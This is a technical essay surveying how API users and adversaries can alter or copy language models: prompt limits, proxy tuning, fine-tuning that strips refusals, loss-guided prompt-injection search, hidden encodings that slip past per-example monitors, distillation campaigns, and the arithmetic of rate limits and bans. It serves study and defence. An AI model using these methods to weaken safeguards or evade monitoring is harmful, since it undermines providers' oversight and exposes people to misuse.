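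### What a prompt can change inside the model

There is also a theoretical reason to expect less from prompts than from fine-tuning. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention lets each token collect information from the tokens before it. An attention head gives each earlier token j a weight a(j), and the weights add up to one. It then collects a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors:

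o = Σ a(j)v(j)

Now put one extra token in front of the text, with value vector v₀, and suppose it attracts a share s of the attention. The softmax reduces all the other weights by the same factor, so the new output is

o′ = (1 − s)o + s·v₀.

If two tokens of the text had attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the extra token takes half the attention, their weights fall to 0.4 and 0.1, which is still a ratio of four to one. The extra token can reduce the text's contribution to the head's output and add its own, but it can't shift the head's attention from one part of the text to another. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that determine the attention weights.

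Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) developed this argument in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and tested it on prefixes made of freely adjustable numbers, which are more flexible than text. A small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order could learn descending order through fine-tuning, but no prefix they trained could make it do so. When a model had learned several tasks during its original training, a prefix could select one of them or combine two, such as adding one to every number and then sorting, but it could not teach the model the unrelated task of counting how often each number appears.

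*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, seems to show the opposite. It proves that a prefix can make even a single attention head with suitable fixed weights approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

The proof uses many prefix tokens, which together work rather like a lookup table. Each input attends mostly to the token for its region of the input space, and that token's value vector holds the answer for the region. More tokens make the table more precise, but the number needed can be enormous. For example, dividing each of ten input dimensions into ten steps gives ten billion regions.

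Both results can hold because the lookup table stores the new function in the prefix and doesn't change how the head distributes attention within the text. The second result assumes weights that suit this purpose, and doesn't show whether a model trained on ordinary text has them. With a text API, every entry also has to be a real token.

The first result is also limited, because the ratio of four to one is guaranteed to stay the same only in the first layer. What the prefix adds there feeds into the next layer, where it can change which tokens attend to which. A prompt can also get the model to write out intermediate steps, which then become part of the text. So the theory gives good reason to expect some skills to be hard to reach with a prompt, but it doesn't identify which skills a large model can't reach this way.

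### Changing the output instead of the prompt

A user can also leave the prompt alone and adjust the large model's choice of each word. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tuned a small model and measured how this changed its logits. They then added the change to the logits of a large model:

new logit = large model + (small model after tuning − small model before tuning)

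In the earlier example, "that" has a logit of −0.5 and a probability of 8%. If tuning raises the small model's logit for "that" by 2 and leaves the logits of the other three words unchanged, the large model's logit for "that" rises to 1.5 and its probability to 39%.

Liu and colleagues used small models with 7 billion weights to close 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama 2 70B and Meta's fine-tuned version. Most of the knowledge still came from the large model, while the small ones supplied the style and behavior of a chat assistant. Undesirable behavior can also carry over. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to weaken the refusals of larger open-weight models.

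The method requires models that share a vocabulary, and it needs the large model's logits or log-probabilities for every plausible next token. Liu and colleagues also applied it to GPT-3.5 using only the top five log-probabilities, but they did so on multiple-choice questions, where a few tokens are enough. Most of the strongest commercial models no longer return any log-probabilities.

Where a provider still supports logit bias, the user can instead send the small model's changes as biases, without seeing any log-probabilities. But the right biases change with each token, so a 500-token reply takes about 500 requests. The API must also let the user continue a partial reply.

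If the API returns only text, the user can request several complete replies and use a small model to choose the best one. This is unlikely to work if the large model almost never writes the kind of reply the user wants, however good the small model is at choosing.

### Hidden abilities and missing ones

Whether a prompt can replace fine-tuning depends largely on what the model can already do. Bringing out an ability that the weights already support is called elicitation. Adding something new is harder, and the difficulty depends on whether the missing thing is a fact or a skill.

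Prompts are good at supplying facts. GEPA instructs the rewriting model to put specialized information about the task into the prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to write programs for an AMD chip. It could already program but lacked enough information about this chip. The feedback included passages from technical manuals relevant to its errors. GPT-4o's programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, even after up to ten rounds of corrections. With a single prompt from GEPA, they used 26.85%.

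An optimized prompt may not be enough to teach a model a skill. Tiwari and colleagues gave a model a puzzle it almost never solved, finding a path between two points in a network. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps because the model had hardly any successes to learn from. When they added GEPA, the model solved only a few puzzles with the first prompts, but these were enough for it to start improving rapidly after about 50 steps. Much of the improvement then came from the weight updates.

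Some improvements come mainly from changing how readily a model flags errors. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models detect faulty citations, GEPA raised Claude Haiku 4.5's balanced accuracy from 70.2% to 76.1%. The model's false-alarm rate fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the share of bad citations it caught also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. With the optimized prompt, Haiku still performed worse than frontier models with the default prompt.

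Changing the weights doesn't necessarily create new skills either. Many of the gains from Gan and Isola's random weight changes were only format corrections, and the gains levelled off as they tried more changes. Gan and Isola leave open how far such a search can go beyond the original model's abilities.

Ordinary tests don't show what a model could have done with a better prompt, so researchers have trained models to hide a known ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and it could also restore other abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover.

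Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting in *The Elicitation Game*, using ordinary password-locked models and a second kind designed to resist elicitation more strongly. Prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it in the more resistant kind on programming tasks.

A prompt containing the password worked, so this failure can't be due to a limit on what prompts can express. The researchers' prompting methods didn't find an equivalent. A password can be practically impossible to guess, and if almost every other prompt produces the same poor answer, the results don't show which prompts are closer to working. Fine-tuning doesn't need to find the password. Naturally trained models may not hide abilities this thoroughly, so these experiments are best treated as a difficult test case.

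Attempts to remove knowledge from a model show a similar weakness. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

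Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that optimized prompts could also recover some unlearned knowledge, but they used gradients to find those prompts. A failed prompt search through a text-only API is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. An evaluator could declare a model safe too early, and an attacker could give up on an ability that a short round of fine-tuning would have uncovered.

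## What changes when the provider offers hosted fine-tuning?

An API user who searches for prompts can't see gradients or change the weights. With hosted fine-tuning, the provider computes the gradients and updates the weights for the user, who can query the new model but not download it.

### What the customer supplies and gets back

In the usual form, supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts x with the replies y that the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The provider then looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that reduces the loss

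−Σ log p(y | x, θ + Δθ), summed over all the examples.

The customer can also supply a reward instead of example replies. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer writes a grader that scores each reply the model produces, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This suits tasks where good answers are easier to recognize than to write.

Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight at once, so a little training can change a model a lot. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B on ten harmful examples. After five gradient steps, the model gave clearly harmful replies to 50% of test requests, up from 0.3%. They got larger effects through OpenAI's hosted service, where they could set only the number of passes over the data.

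The provider uses gradients to change the weights but still doesn't show them to the customer, so they don't directly help anyone who wants to optimize an input.

### How much training does it take to weaken refusals?

Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful requests before and after hosted fine-tuning. The table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, gave a reply the highest score on a five-point harm scale.

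| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content, designed to weaken refusals | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, another such collection | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons harmless data might do damage: the model may forget some of its safety training, or learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse.

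Newer models have the same weakness, but the size of the effect varies widely. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports training 16 models on harmless questions with slightly altered answers. On Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of safe replies fell from 99.6% to 54.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 97.0% to 52.1% on another. Safety scores also fell on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano. The hosted models were trained on the full set of about 52,000 samples, and the 1,000 in the title refers only to the open-weight models.

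The tests on open-weight models included a comparison with unaltered data, but the hosted tests did not. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe replies fell from 94.4% to 88.5% after fine-tuning on unaltered data and to 33.7% after fine-tuning on altered data. On a different set of requests, fine-tuning on unaltered data lowered the share from 78.9% to 34.8%. A provider could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training data depending on which requests it tests.

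Harmless training data doesn't always weaken a model's refusals, but data chosen for that purpose can weaken them substantially. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training on ordinary harmless data left the average harm score of the same Llama model almost unchanged (1.01 before, 1.00 after), but other harmless datasets with the same answers made the model less safe. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%.

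Refusal rates can also be an incomplete measure of safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini refused more often than the open-weight models in the study, but that some of its answers after harmless training were more toxic than before, including one that contained a death threat.

Guo and colleagues also put up to ten of their altered examples in the prompt instead of training on them, and this had no effect on safety. Other prompts do get past refusals, but here examples of this kind worked only when the model was fine-tuned on them.

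### The training loss as a search signal

A fine-tuning service can also help someone attack the original model. Many services report the training loss so that developers can see whether training is working. If a training step is so small that the model barely changes, the reported loss is close to the original model's loss. An attacker can use it to estimate how likely that model is to give a particular reply to a particular input, which is what providers conceal when they withhold log-probabilities.

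*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used this signal to guide a search like the gradient-free ones described earlier. The search optimized the text around each of 40 prompt injections. In a control run, the same search received random numbers instead of losses.

| Target | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
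| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The losses added about 21 percentage points on each model. The control run also beat the original injections, probably because the search kept the best of 45 versions of each, and some random changes help.

Labunets and colleagues count 90 fine-tuning requests per injection, but each request measured the loss of about 1,000 candidates, so the search used about 90,000 loss measurements. That is roughly a third of the 256,000 in a standard GCG run. The search took about 15 hours per injection on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning was free at the time, so the experiment cost less than $10, all of it for testing the results.

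Labunets and colleagues reported the weakness to Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google ruled out the tiny training steps the attack used and began requiring batches of at least four examples, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. The researchers warn that restrictions like these also take useful controls away from honest developers. They believe some other companies' services may have had the same weakness, but they tested only Google's.

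### Why checking examples one by one has limits

The obvious defence is to screen the training data. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers run classifiers on uploaded examples and reject datasets with too much flagged content. Better classifiers help against openly harmful data. In 2023, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues tried, while their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 examples. But neither flagged ten other examples from the same study with no openly harmful content.

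In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that no checker that looks at each example separately can solve this problem. Suppose two people agree that ending a letter with "best wishes" means yes and ending it with "kind regards" means no. Nobody else can discover the message by reading one letter, because both endings are normal. Fine-tuning can similarly give a hidden meaning to unimportant variations in a model's answers.

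In the ideal case, the attacker's examples, taken one at a time, have the same distribution as honest ones. If a checker flags example z with probability g(z), the average of g is then the same for both, so a checker that catches 30% of the attacker's examples must also flag 30% of the honest ones. The same limit applies to a monitor that reads the finished model's replies one at a time.

Real attacks can only approximate this, but Davies and colleagues came close. After hosted fine-tuning on 1,035 examples, GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of 61 forbidden multiple-choice questions, and 96.7% when two additional monitors checked each exchange. The same monitors were effective against two earlier methods, reducing their success from 90.2% to 34.4% and from 62.3% to 16.4%.

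These percentages overstate the practical danger. A choice between four answers conveys at most two bits, and the attackers needed similar questions with known answers for training. Davies and colleagues sketched a way to get free text one letter at a time but didn't test it, and they don't consider their attack the most practical one. Their argument also doesn't cover defences that look for patterns across many examples. They showed that an attacker can make these patterns harder to find, but not that finding them is impossible.

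### Defences beyond the training data

A provider can test the fine-tuned model, whatever the training data looked like. OpenAI tests each one in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts, and blocks it if too many replies in a category fail. It also tells the customer which categories the model failed. Honest developers need this information to fix their data, but it also gives attackers feedback.

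Standard tests can miss a model that misbehaves only under special conditions. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave clearly harmful replies to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and 63.3% of those containing a secret trigger.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could look for suspicious patterns in the data, then test the model for the behaviour those patterns suggested. It audited each of eight malicious and five harmless models 20 times. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 56.2% of the malicious cases, compared with 23.1% when it could only read the data and 19.4% when it could only run a standard safety test. It caught every type of attack at least once.

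A detection rate of 56% may still be too low for routine use. If ten of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious, the agent would catch about six and, at a 1% false alarm rate, raise about 100 false alarms. That rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits. Some false alarms were partly justified, since harmless training had weakened the model's refusals.

The provider can also add safety examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. When they fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, adding 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Neither model became as safe as it had been before fine-tuning.

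Safeguards outside the model don't depend on the model refusing requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can remove safeguards stored in the weights, while controls in the surrounding software can survive unless the attacker also controls that software. This is an advantage of hosted fine-tuning over releasing the weights. But a safety classifier that uses the main model's internal activations, like the first stage of Anthropic's system, might need retesting after fine-tuning, because training changes those activations. Davies and colleagues' attack would also remain a problem for any classifier that judges each exchange separately.

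The provider can avoid much of the risk by limiting who can fine-tune, which models they can use and which settings they can change.

### Who still offers it in late 2026?

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and those that hadn't recently queried a fine-tuned model lost access in July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. The notice doesn't give a reason, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI considers fine-tuning too dangerous.

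OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. It scheduled nano for shutdown in October 2026, on the same day as o4-mini, which a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* described as the only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will leave the API on January 14, 2027. A fine-tuned model remains available only as long as the original model does, so a customer who trains one on the last possible day may have it for about a week.

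Google still offers supervised fine-tuning, with an optional automatic evaluation of the finished model (Google Cloud, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*). In June, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) listed the tunable models as Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Pro and Flash models from the 2.5 generation, so the "Pro" in the headline is the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

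Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its cloud and was still expanding reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It also tests the fine-tuned model before the customer can deploy it.

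Egler and colleagues note that Anthropic opened Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, to fine-tuning through Amazon's Bedrock service in 2024. None of the models named here belongs to OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-6 series, and Google's June list did not include Gemini 4. A customer who wants to change how the newest models behave may therefore have to rely on prompts or train a different model to imitate those models.

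## Can an adversary copy a model through its API and fine-tune the copy?

A customer who can't fine-tune one of the newest models can still save its answers and train a different model on them. This is called distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the new one as the student. Whoever trains the student has its weights, so they can compute gradients, fine-tune it on anything and run it without the provider's classifiers. How useful this is depends on how much of the teacher's behavior the student learns.

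### What the student learns from

With a text-only API, distillation is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student learns to give the teacher's replies a higher probability. If the API returned log-probabilities for every token, the student could instead learn from the teacher's whole distribution, with the loss

−Σ t(i) log s(i)

at each position, where t(i) is the teacher's probability for token i and s(i) is the student's. The slope for each of the student's logits is then s(i) − t(i).

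In the earlier example with four possible next words, a student that starts at 0.25 for each word gets slopes of −0.19 for "all", −0.08 for "the", 0.10 for "your" and 0.17 for "that". If the API returns only one sampled word, say "all", the slopes are −0.75 for "all" and 0.25 for the rest. Over many samples, the slopes average out to the first set. Hiding log-probabilities therefore makes distillation noisier, so it needs more replies, but the student still learns the same probabilities.

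In practice, a copy may miss rare behaviour, because a sample of ordinary replies may never include it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports experiments with teacher models that had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time. Student models trained on sampled text picked up little of this behaviour, while those trained on logits could pick up much more. Broader traits did transfer through text. Students even picked up some of a teacher's benchmark performance from number sequences with no apparent connection to the benchmark.

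### How much of the teacher does a student acquire?

"Copying a model" can mean recovering its weights, imitating it on some tasks, or matching its general capability. Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer's weight matrix, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. Distillation doesn't try to recover any weights, so the student model can have a different design and be much smaller than the original.

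A student model can learn to imitate a teacher on a narrow task from few examples, though it may not be learning much. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained small models on mathematics answers and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 examples and nothing more from 900. It could already do this kind of mathematics and had only learned the answer format. SmolLM2-360M, which started at 3.5%, gained 7.5 points from 1,000 examples, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. Ten times as many examples roughly doubled the gain, so teaching a missing skill seems to take far more examples than bringing out an existing one. The answers came from existing datasets instead of a live teacher, and Khilar tested only one student that lacked the skill.

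Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested a more dangerous case. They fine-tuned open-weight models on a protected frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then scored them on eight requests about chemical weapons. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the training closed:

(student after training − student before) / (frontier model without safeguards − student before).

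For Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the result was about 39%, and it rose with the frontier model's capability and the amount of training data. An AI judge produced the scores by comparing written answers. The judge agreed with human experts on 88% of pairs, compared with 72% for a rule that always prefers the longer answer, but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted.

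Those exchanges contained nothing that a harmful-content classifier should block. Training on answers about other sciences or engineering helped much less, and training directly on harmful material helped more. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, makes the stronger claim that distillation can contribute to dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no figures.

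None of these experiments produced a student that matched its teacher's general capabilities. The White House also said in an April 2026 memo that foreign distillers had not reproduced the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### Does hiding the reasoning help?

The reasoning that leads to an answer can be the most useful part of the training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares student models trained on a teacher model's full reasoning, on reasoning rewritten to be poor training data, and on final answers alone. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K.

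| Student | Full reasoning | Rewritten reasoning | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The last column probably exaggerates the protection from hiding a model's reasoning. A student trained on bare answers learns to skip the working, so it may do worse than it did before training. But an API that hides the reasoning still returns an answer, which often includes an explanation or the steps of a solution.

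The loss was smaller when the visible output was informative. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), student models learned to carry out tasks on websites from records of a teacher's runs. They succeeded on 41.5% of test tasks when the records included the teacher's reasoning and on 33.6% when the records contained only its actions. Truncating each piece of reasoning was worse than removing it, with success rates of 31.0% and 26.8% at two truncation lengths, possibly because the students learned to stop reasoning partway through.

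The same paper has some indirect evidence about summaries, which many providers now return. When the researchers gave the teacher a larger thinking budget, the student's success rate fell to 24.4%. They guess that the teacher did more of its thinking out of sight and wrote down a condensed version. If so, a summary may be a poor substitute for the original for training.

This protection works only while the reasoning stays hidden. Anthropic reports that several companies found ways to extract it from Claude. One of them did so after a trial of more than 12,000 requests in which most attempts failed.

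### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts.

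The September report describes much larger campaigns and names more companies:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
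| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

A big company could afford even the largest of these. If each reply had 1,000 tokens, the output would cost about $3.8 million for 151 million exchanges and $400,000 for 16 million, at F5's price for Claude Opus 4.8. The actual bills could be very different, because coding agents send long inputs and some of the accounts used stolen cards or keys.

A distiller can also relay its own customers' questions instead of writing new ones. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's replies as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It spread the requests over 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. DeepSeek reportedly did something similar. Relaying gives the distiller a varied supply of real questions, and the traffic looks like ordinary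 use because real users wrote the requests. It also exposed those customers' data, including passwords and company code, to a third party they didn't know about.

Google had reported a smaller case in February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world but names none.

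On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, it calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes it as saying that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not claim that the government directed them.

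None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had also not replied to a Chinese newspaper in June. China's Commerce Ministry has responded instead, saying that the American accusations lack evidence and that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. Its statement is available in English in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

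Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations, because it competes with the companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and, in Moonshot's case, information that matched the public profiles of senior staff, but outsiders can't check the logs. Google's report and the advisory make it more credible that large-scale distillation takes place, but they are weaker support for Anthropic's exact counts, some of which may include uses other than training, such as grading.

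It is harder still to know how much the exchanges improved the resulting models. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said that its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable. A US official then accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build it, according to WDEZ (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical work. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Claude Opus but not Fable. Settling the question would require comparing K3 with a version trained without Claude's outputs, which nobody outside Moonshot can do.

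### Do refusals carry over?

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. This is true of the classifiers, which are separate models whose outputs the student is never trained on, but it oversimplifies what happens to the model's own behaviour.

A student model can pick up its teacher's attitude to risk. In *Imprinting* (2026), a student trained by a teacher willing to accept harm to people made the same kind of choice, while one trained by a cautious teacher chose the safer option. Refusals are harder to pick up because the teacher refuses only certain requests. Someone who collects millions of coding answers will get few refusals and can delete them.

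Distillation can also weaken the student's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The format of the training prompts made this worse. Hosted fine-tuning on harmless data has similar effects, as expected, since the training is much the same.

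The effects are mixed. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment* (2026), a model distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32.0% of harmless prompts in a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary instruction-trained model. It produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts (10.5% against 4.9%), but leaked about half as much in one test of attacks on private information (49.7% against 96.5%).

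Whether the student inherits refusals doesn't matter very much to a determined adversary. Qi and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning can undo trained refusals, and the student's owner can fine-tune it this way. Kaunismaa and colleagues started from open-weight models that no longer refused anything. The student's capabilities limit the adversary more than its refusals do.

### Is the copy useful for attacking the original?

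An adversary could also use the student as a surrogate for attacks on the teacher. Training the student on the teacher's replies should help, but two models can give similar outputs and still have very different gradients.

Suppose the teacher's loss is x and the student's is x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The losses never differ by more than 0.01. But the teacher's slope is always 1, while the student's is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. A search that follows the student's slope would often move x in the wrong direction for the teacher.

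Real models probably aren't this badly matched, but Sitawarin and colleagues found no clear benefit from training a surrogate on a language model's replies. Distilling a model is therefore much more useful for getting a copy to retrain than for estimating the original's gradients.

### What private weights still prevent

If a developer publishes the weights, an adversary gets the whole model and can skip distillation. The table compares what happens to each safeguard.

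| Safeguard | Published weights | Private weights | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The user can train them away | The user needs a jailbreak or hosted fine-tuning | The owner can train away any that remain |
| Safety classifiers | The user can leave them out | The provider runs them on every exchange | Absent |
| Patches | The user can keep the old version | The provider can apply them to everyone | No effect |
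| Account bans | No effect | The user loses access | They stop only further collection |

No experiment has compared all these routes on one current model. The study by Kaunismaa and colleagues comes closest, because its scale sets a jailbroken frontier model at 100%. An adversary who finds a working jailbreak gets all of the frontier model's ability in this field, while one who trains a copy on harmless answers closes about 39% of the gap. Stolen or published weights would also give 100%, with no further need to get past the provider's safeguards. The jailbreak beats the copy on this measure, but it stops working once the provider patches it or bans the account, while the copy keeps working.

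Earlier experiments suggest that, for the same model, changing the weights controls behavior more reliably than changing the inputs. Guo and colleagues' altered examples weakened refusals only when the model was trained on them, and Hofstätter and colleagues recovered some hidden abilities only through fine-tuning. If the target model's weights are private and its provider doesn't offer fine-tuning, an adversary can try such training only on a weaker model.

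Private weights also let a provider change the model's defences during a campaign. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cyber-related outputs from Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. A provider that protects only its newest model leaves its older models available to copy, and it can't control its competitors' safeguards.

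Distillers can also exploit new releases. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. A student doesn't receive the teacher's later improvements, so its owner has to query the API again each time to copy them. Each new round of queries gives the provider another chance to stop the collection, but the provider can't recall exchanges the distiller has already saved or a student whose weights are already public.

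A provider can also make its outputs less useful for training. Anthropic summarizes Claude's reasoning and now restricts how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions defences that make student models perform worse, as the rewritten reasoning did. The US advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that honest customers flagged by mistake would then get worse answers and have no way to find out. A developer testing a model from several accounts could easily look suspicious.

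## Do rate limits, account bans and monitoring stop a determined adversary?

A provider can interrupt a search or a distillation campaign while the queries are still arriving. It has three controls for this:

- A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time, whatever they contain.
- A penalty, such as a warning or a ban, follows when a classifier has flagged enough of an account's queries.
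- Stateful monitoring judges a query together with earlier ones and can reveal a pattern that no single query shows.

### What a speed limit does

A rate limit slows a search but doesn't increase the number of queries it needs, because each reply still gives the attacker as much information. If a search needs Q queries and each of A accounts can send r queries a minute, it takes at least Q/(A·r) minutes. If each account sent 50 queries a minute, ten accounts would cut UK AISI's 660,000-query search from nine days to 22 hours, and a hundred would cut it to just over two hours.

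The delay still has some value. The provider may retrain its classifier in the meantime, which can undo part of the search's progress. A slow search also gives the provider more time to detect the adversary and ban the accounts.

Distillation campaigns can stay far below any ordinary per-account rate limit. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day to Alibaba, from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account therefore averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day, while a limit of 50 a minute allows 72,000 a day. The accounts that relayed Moonshot's customer requests averaged fewer than six a day each. A limit low enough to slow these accounts would make the service useless to most customers.

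Tight limits also hurt honest users with large jobs. An auditor who needs 30,000 replies at 50 a minute to rule out a rare failure waits ten hours, and has to wait again for each additional kind of request.

### The arithmetic of bans

If the provider bans an account after k flagged queries and the whole search produces F flags, the attacker needs about F/k accounts.

The table shows the results for k = 10, using query totals from attacks and campaigns described earlier. The share of flagged queries is assumed in the first three rows. The last row uses 0.05%, the share of live traffic that Anthropic's two-stage classifier flagged in its trial.

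| Activity | Queries | Share flagged | Flags | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search for one harmful reply | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Repeated sampling for one harmful reply | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 900 |
| One-bit search for a reusable attack | 660,000 | 50% | 330,000 | 33,000 |
| Distillation on harmless questions | 16 million | 0.05% | 8,000 | 800 |

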